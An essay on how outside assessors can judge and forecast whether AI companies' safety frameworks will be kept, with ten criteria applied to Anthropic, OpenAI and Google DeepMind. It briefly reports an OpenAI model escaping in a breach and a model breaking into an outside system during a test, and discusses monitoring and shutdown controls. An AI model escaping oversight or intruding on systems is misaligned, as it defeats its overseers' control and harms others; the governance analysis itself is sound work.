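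A question that is easy to check can also fail to measure what people care about. One trader on the market about the 2023 promises worried that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on. The trader put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem at about 5%.

The choice of judge matters too. That market left the answer to its creator and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee. If they disagreed, they would turn to a list of five people. The third was Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy. All of them knew the subject well, but assessors would do better to choose judges with no connection to the company.

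The most detailed forecast still open is FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027*. It gives a 78% chance that before May 21, 2027, Anthropic will either state publicly that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds or activate equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement doesn't count, because it concerned the company's overall pace of research and named no model. FutureSearch thinks Anthropic is more likely to activate the safeguards than to state that a model has crossed a threshold. Its main reasons for doubt are that Anthropic might delay its next risk report or describe the new measures as ordinary policy updates. The forecast will score 0.05 if the event happens and 0.61 if it doesn't.

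Assessors could start with promises that are due soon. According to its archive of goals, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies by December 15, 2026, and its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. Assessors could also forecast whether, before July 2027, Anthropic will weaken its rules on when it must delay development. Replacing those rules with others at least as strong would not count as weakening them.

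Forecasting only that Anthropic will change its policy would be too easy. The company revised it eight times between September 2023 and December 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. If revisions came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next six months would be 71%. At the faster pace of 2026, it would be 93%. Assessors should have to forecast better than simple calculations like these before anyone gives much weight to their opinions.

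Measuring an assessor's accuracy would take many questions. A perfectly calibrated assessor who always says 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, but luck would typically move the average by about 0.14 over three independent questions and by about 0.04 over 38. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* used 38 questions to compare specialists with superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. The two groups did about equally well overall, so a panel of assessors shouldn't consist only of AI experts.

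An assessor who forecasts conduct well may still be unable to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. But assessors could forecast events that bear on a safeguard's strength, such as whether outside testers will find a general way around a company's biological filters within a year of their release.

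## Which criteria should be used to judge a framework in advance?

An assessor can forecast what a company will do by looking for features that helped or hurt similar promises elsewhere. The ten proposed criteria below group those features under the four conditions. No regulator uses them as a set, and nobody has tested whether companies that meet them behave better.

| Condition | Criterion | What counts as a pass | Strength of the evidence |
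|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1. Rules for changing the text | 30 days' public notice of any weakening, with reasons and a marked comparison | Moderate: disputes over construction budgets, and Anthropic's late changes |
| In force | 2. Counted record | A public list of every promise that has fallen due, with two-thirds kept on time and as first worded | Weak: AI companies' records are short |
| Recognised in time | 3. A threshold outsiders can check | Independent readers with the same evidence agree four times in five | Strong that vague wording causes disagreement |
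| Recognised in time | 4. A margin for fast progress | Work on safeguards starts early enough to finish at the fastest recent pace | Moderate: late projects, and Anthropic's own threshold |
| Recognised in time | 5. A process for unlisted risks | A search at least twice a year, covering testing and internal use, with published results | Weak: a few incidents |
| Carried out | 6. A decision-maker and a consequence | A named role decides, and work stops by default until safeguards are ready | Weak for naming someone, moderate for the default |
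| Carried out | 7. Breach costs more than compliance | The expected penalty exceeds the cost of a plausible delay | Moderate: climate targets and the chemical industry |
| Carried out | 8. Rehearsal | An exercise in the past year, with its faults and fixes published | Weak: mixed results from epidemics and banks |
| Sufficient | 9. Safeguards that exist | They work on current models, or have a date, a budget and staff | Moderate: the clearest lesson from past emergencies |
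| Sufficient | 10. Independent review | Reviewers the company doesn't choose alone see the evidence before the decision and publish without a veto | Moderate: Norway's roads and the Nimrod inquiry |

The pass marks, such as 30 days or two-thirds, are judgement calls. An assessor could choose others, but should set them before reading the framework.

### Will the promise still be in force?

California's SB 53 lets a company publish a changed framework up to 30 days after changing it. Anthropic goes further in version 3.4 of its policy, promising to publish any new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record what has changed. Under that rule, a company could still weaken a promise and rely on the weaker version the same day. If Anthropic had been required to give 30 days' notice, the narrower security standard it introduced on May 14, 2025 would have taken effect on June 13.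 Claude Opus 4 came out on May 22, so Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard or delay the release.

A framework ought to change as people learn more, and this criterion allows that. It requires notice only for weakening, so a company can tighten its rules at once, and can loosen a rule that has turned out badly if it gives notice first. Anthropic, for example, could have given a month's notice of its move from three-monthly to six-monthly testing and still met the criterion. Waiting would do harm if a company discovered that one of its safeguards was itself dangerous, so the criterion needs an exception for urgent changes that an outside reviewer approves.

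To compile the counted record, an assessor lists each promise that has fallen due and compares the result with the original wording. This could punish candour, since a company that reports its own lapses supplies the evidence against itself. Suppose two companies have each had 20 promises fall due. One reports 15 kept and 5 broken, while the other reports 5 kept and doesn't mention the rest. Counting only reported results gives the first company a success rate of 75% and the second 100%. If the assessor allows for the 15 unreported promises, the second company's rate could be anything from 25% to 100%.

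Publishing that range removes much of the unfairness. Requiring a complete list removes more, because a company then cannot pass by staying silent. Some penalty for admitting failures will remain, because journalists can write about five admitted failures but not about fifteen hidden ones.

### Will the company recognise the threshold in time?

An assessor can test a threshold by giving several outsiders its wording and the same evidence about a past model, then counting how often they agree on whether the model crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research would probably fail this test. METR could not settle whether a model had crossed it after eleven weeks inside the company, and Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

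The margin matters because a company needs time to notice a new ability and more time to respond. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, arguing that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one. Anthropic estimated past growth in effective compute at about 35-fold a year. At that rate, sixfold growth takes six months, or three months if progress runs twice as fast. By a rough calculation, a company that tests every three months and needs six months to install a safeguard must allow for nine months of growth, which is about 14-fold at the old pace and more than 200-fold at double the pace.

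OpenAI's experience shows the risk of leaving no margin for error. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for all models above a certain level of ability.

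No list of risks will be complete, so an assessor should also check how a company looks for new ones and at which stage of a model's life. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Some frameworks still concentrate on released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger comes from a model getting round human oversight.

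### Will the company do what it said?

Naming a decision-maker achieves little if that person can simply let work continue. Months before OpenAI's models escaped, two employees e-mailed senior executives to warn them about security. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives chose to proceed, answering that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

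A rule that stops work by default is harder to ignore. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that stops a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under that rule, the on-call staff who saw suspicious activity in June would have needed evidence to keep the evaluation running.

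We can roughly estimate whether a breach costs more than compliance. At Anthropic's February 2026 revenue, a six-week delay might have cost $160 million in sales. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed $320 million to outweigh that. California's $1 million penalty is far too small. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $420 million for a company with a $14 billion turnover. That might deter a company from breaching its framework to avoid a six-week delay, but not a six-month one. The European Commission would also have to prove a breach of the AI Act and impose the full fine.

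An assessor should check which document contains a promise, because a state attorney general may be able to enforce one in a compliance document but not one that appears only in a voluntary policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document in May, which applies the "relevant parts" of its Preparedness Framework.

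Rehearsal has the weakest support of these three criteria, so a failure here should prompt questions rather than distrust of the whole framework. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the company's early plan for "safety drills" to test how its culture would hold up in an emergency. More recently, OpenAI announced that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. An outsider could check that claim by timing an unannounced drill.

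### Would the safeguards be enough?

An assessor can find out whether a safeguard works on today's models and what the company has spent on it, though nobody can test it on a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company that already pays such a cost gives better evidence of its intentions than one that promises "appropriate monitoring" later.

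A safety case can show how a company concludes from such measures that a model is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use these arguments to justify both developing and deploying a model. A company can't make the case for a future model until that model exists, so it can only promise one in its framework. But an assessor can study the company's latest case for its current models.

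Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has much the same structure. It divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the last of these with four further claims about earlier models, deliberately flawed training, the actual training process and its own tests. A critic can challenge any of these claims separately. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several claims at once.

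Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, and it isn't clear how well they will transfer to AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate about AI safety cases "nascent" and propose rethinking its foundations. OpenAI says AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways with each gain in ability. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) nevertheless calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as a "north star".

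These guidelines contain several useful checks, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out in detail:

- The document must cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
- A colleague writes a dissent report looking for holes in the argument, and the training team must reply.
- Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
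- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI publishes its findings after a serious incident.

The dissent report is a good answer to the complacency that ruined the Nimrod safety case, because it requires someone to look for reasons why the system might be unsafe. The vetoes are less reassuring, because everyone who holds one works for OpenAI and they may all face the same release date. At publication, OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally and expected to revise them.

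Common standards would make it easier to judge whether a company's safeguards are enough. In its October 2026 paper, AISI sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent, and it hopes that joint work with developers will eventually inform formal standards. An assessor could judge a company's safeguards against these practices, but AISI is not trying to impose them, and companies are free to ignore them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

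### Who reviews the company, and on what terms?

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms of a review can vary, even between the same two organisations.

| Review | What the reviewers could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | It could review and edit the summary before METR signed off |
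| Misalignment, October | The internal version of the August risk report | It could veto publication, but redacted nothing |
| AI research, November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | It could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Full review under version 3.4 | The whole risk report, with only legally necessary redactions | Reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish |

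METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic for the September evaluation. Jurkovic and colleagues started their October review before Anthropic announced a new approach to independent evaluators, so they expected different terms for later work.

The terms in version 3.4 are the best of the four on paper. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee Anthropic, must approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review. Reviewers can have no financial interest in the company and must say whether the public redactions are reasonable. But they receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have approved it, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier, but at present outsiders may publish their objections after the company has acted.

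Outside review can help even before the reviewers begin. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for cases of models breaking into outside systems missed one. The company found this fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is a single case, but it suggests that preparing evidence for outside reviewers can expose what an internal check has missed.

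Publishing criteria invites gaming. Review is easy to game because a company can earn praise for announcing a review and later limit what the reviewers see. A dispute at OpenAI shows why an assessor should wait for the details. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's work from inside, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo was to send six evaluators for four months. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

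Even a company with good intentions may change its mind about giving evaluators access. Korbak, Wang and Balesni raised this worry in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. They urged the company to honour chief executive Sam Altman's public commitment to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. They also feared that their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking openly to outside experts. Their letter gives only their side of the dismissals, but no review contract can remove the risk they describe, and evaluators learn a great deal from staff who feel free to talk.

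To guard against this, an assessor can ask reviewers afterwards what they requested, what they received and what they could not publish. The assessor can also choose at random which promises to examine closely, and announce the choice only after the company has published its framework. A company could still prepare for every check, but it would then be doing much of what the criteria are meant to encourage.

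### How detailed should a framework be?

Criteria like these favour detailed frameworks, but people disagree about how much detail is wise. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others treats this as one of the choices California faces in applying SB 53. Under the law's "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own practices, because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. Those bodies can't check a framework that has too little detail, but too much could commit companies to methods that soon become obsolete. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which have a stake in this dispute.

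Anthropic has moved steadily towards flexibility. In October 2024 it replaced lists of specific safeguards with standards for what they should achieve, and stopped setting its tests in advance. In version 3.4 of its framework, it calls a list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It also admits that if developers rely on safety arguments instead, their ideas of a good argument may be very different. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Without them, the developer judges its own argument, and flexibility mostly benefits the company.

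The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of detail. Technical methods go out of date quickly, so a company has good reason not to name the exact test or filter it will use in two years. Deadlines, decision-makers, reviewers' rights and the rules for changing the text go out of date much more slowly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule specifies when work must stop but would still make sense if the company replaced its whole monitoring system. A framework needs this more durable kind of detail to meet seven of the ten criteria (all except 3, 4 and 9).

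The state laws also discourage detail, because a company can comply more easily with a vague framework than with a precise one. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum level of detail for every company. New York's law goes some way towards this, but how much it helps will depend on how strictly the state interprets "in detail".

### Applying the criteria to AI-driven research

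For each condition, the assessor reports two numbers. The lower number counts the criteria that the framework clearly passes. The upper number also includes criteria that a reasonable person could judge either as passed or as failed. These numbers are not probabilities, so passing two of three criteria does not mean the framework has a 67% chance of meeting the condition.

The table applies the criteria to the provisions on AI-driven research in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, so the results for OpenAI may soon change.

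| Condition | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 0–1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Recognised in time | 0–1 of 3 | 0–2 of 3 | 0–2 of 3 |
| Carried out | 0–2 of 3 | 1–2 of 3 | 0–1 of 3 |
| Sufficient | 0–2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

**In force.** None of the three companies promises a month's notice before weakening its rules. Anthropic's record could pass or fail, depending on what the assessor counts. It met five of the seven roadmap goals it has closed, which is more than two-thirds, but if the assessor adds the six promises in its main policy, the total falls to 6 of 13. The other two frameworks do not commit their companies to publishing a list of promises and results.

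Anthropic fails the **recognised in time** criterion on two points, its threshold and its margin. Outsiders could not check the threshold conclusively, and Anthropic reached it before one of the main safeguards was due. Its regular risk reports, which must explain how it decides which risks to assess, might count as a search for new risks.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Critical threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be achieving a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders could compare dates, but OpenAI would decide what counts as a generation. The framework includes a process for adding new risk categories but sets no fixed margin. Google DeepMind's threshold for acceleration is a "substantial" increase over historical rates, with no number given. However,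 it uses early warning tests, which are meant to flag a model that might cross a threshold before the next round of testing, and it has added new risks to its framework.

OpenAI gets the table's only clear pass, on whether its framework would be carried out. Its leadership makes decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and if a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The escape clause about rivals could weaken this. Anthropic names its decision-makers but must delay development in only two situations, so its result on this criterion is doubtful. Google DeepMind's earlier text, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, named councils that could approve a response, but the company no longer names them. The criterion on costs is doubtful for all three companies because of the EU's large maximum fine. None of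 them promises to publish the results of a rehearsal.

**Sufficient.** Anthropic has set goals with dates and offers reviewers good terms, but it treats security against state attackers as a recommendation for the industry and requires a full outside review only in some cases. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework did not specify safeguards for self-improvement at the Critical level or guarantee reviewers a right to publish. OpenAI's result could rise to 0–2 if it writes its recent measures into the new framework. Google DeepMind recommends security levels but gives no dates for them, and whether it adopts them may depend on its rivals.

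Adding up the rows would give Anthropic 0–6, OpenAI 1–4 and Google DeepMind 0–3. OpenAI would lead on clear passes and Anthropic on possible ones, so the winner would depend on how the assessor treated doubtful cases. Weights would add another arbitrary choice, because there is no data on which criteria matter most. A total would also let strong terms for reviewers offset a promise that the company can drop without notice. Separate rows are more useful to a regulator, who can see that notice of changes is missing from all three frameworks and that OpenAI most needs to put its safeguards and outside reviews into binding text.

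These are also a single assessor's verdicts, so a difference of one point means little until a second person has graded the same texts.

### Would the criteria have worked in May 2025?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025, and enough has happened since then to compare its results with later events.

| Criterion | Verdict on the May 2025 text | What happened by December 2026 |
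|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules for changing the text | Fail: no notice required | Anthropic replaced the policy nine months later |
| 2. Counted record | Fail: several late, broken or altered promises | It withdrew its promise to pause |
| 3. Checkable threshold | Fail: judging an entry-level researcher's whole job | By February 2026 it found a crossing hard to rule out |
| 4. Margin | Fail: no fixed buffer | It met a revised threshold before its monitoring was due |
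| 5. Unlisted risks | Fail: no protections for the tests themselves | A model broke into an outside system during a test in January 2026 |
| 6. Decision-maker and consequence | Pass: restrict or pause if safeguards were not ready | It removed this requirement |
| 7. Cost of a breach | Fail: no large penalty | It withdrew the promise before it became due |
| 8. Rehearsal | Fail: exercises planned, but no published results | No clear evidence either way |
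| 9. Existing safeguards | Fail: ASL-4 security still undefined | Security against states became a recommendation |
| 10. Independent review | Fail: expert advice and a yearly check of procedure | METR received eleven weeks of access |

Nine of the criteria have a known outcome, and the assessor's verdict matched it in seven. Trouble followed in eight of the nine cases, so someone who had failed the policy on every criterion would have been right in eight. The assessor was wrong to trust the promise to pause and underestimated the outside review. These cases also amount to far fewer than nine independent tests, because the rewrite of February 2026 ended several promises at once.

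The larger problem is hindsight, because the criteria come partly from Anthropic's history and so can be expected to fit it. Someone writing criteria in May 2025 might have given more weight to other features, such as the duty to argue that a model's most pressing misalignment risks were under control, and reached a more favourable verdict.

Hindsight can also make a reasonable decision look like an obvious warning sign. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard that month, it said its main concern about weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this more likely through a jailbreak than through theft by an insider. A fair assessor at the time could have accepted that reason and still objected to the timing.

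A better test would apply the criteria to frameworks that were not used to choose them. An assessor could fix the ten pass marks now, apply them to OpenAI's next framework on the day it appears, and publish a forecast of whether the company will keep each promise in it. If companies that pass a criterion keep no more of their promises than companies that fail it, the assessor should drop that criterion.
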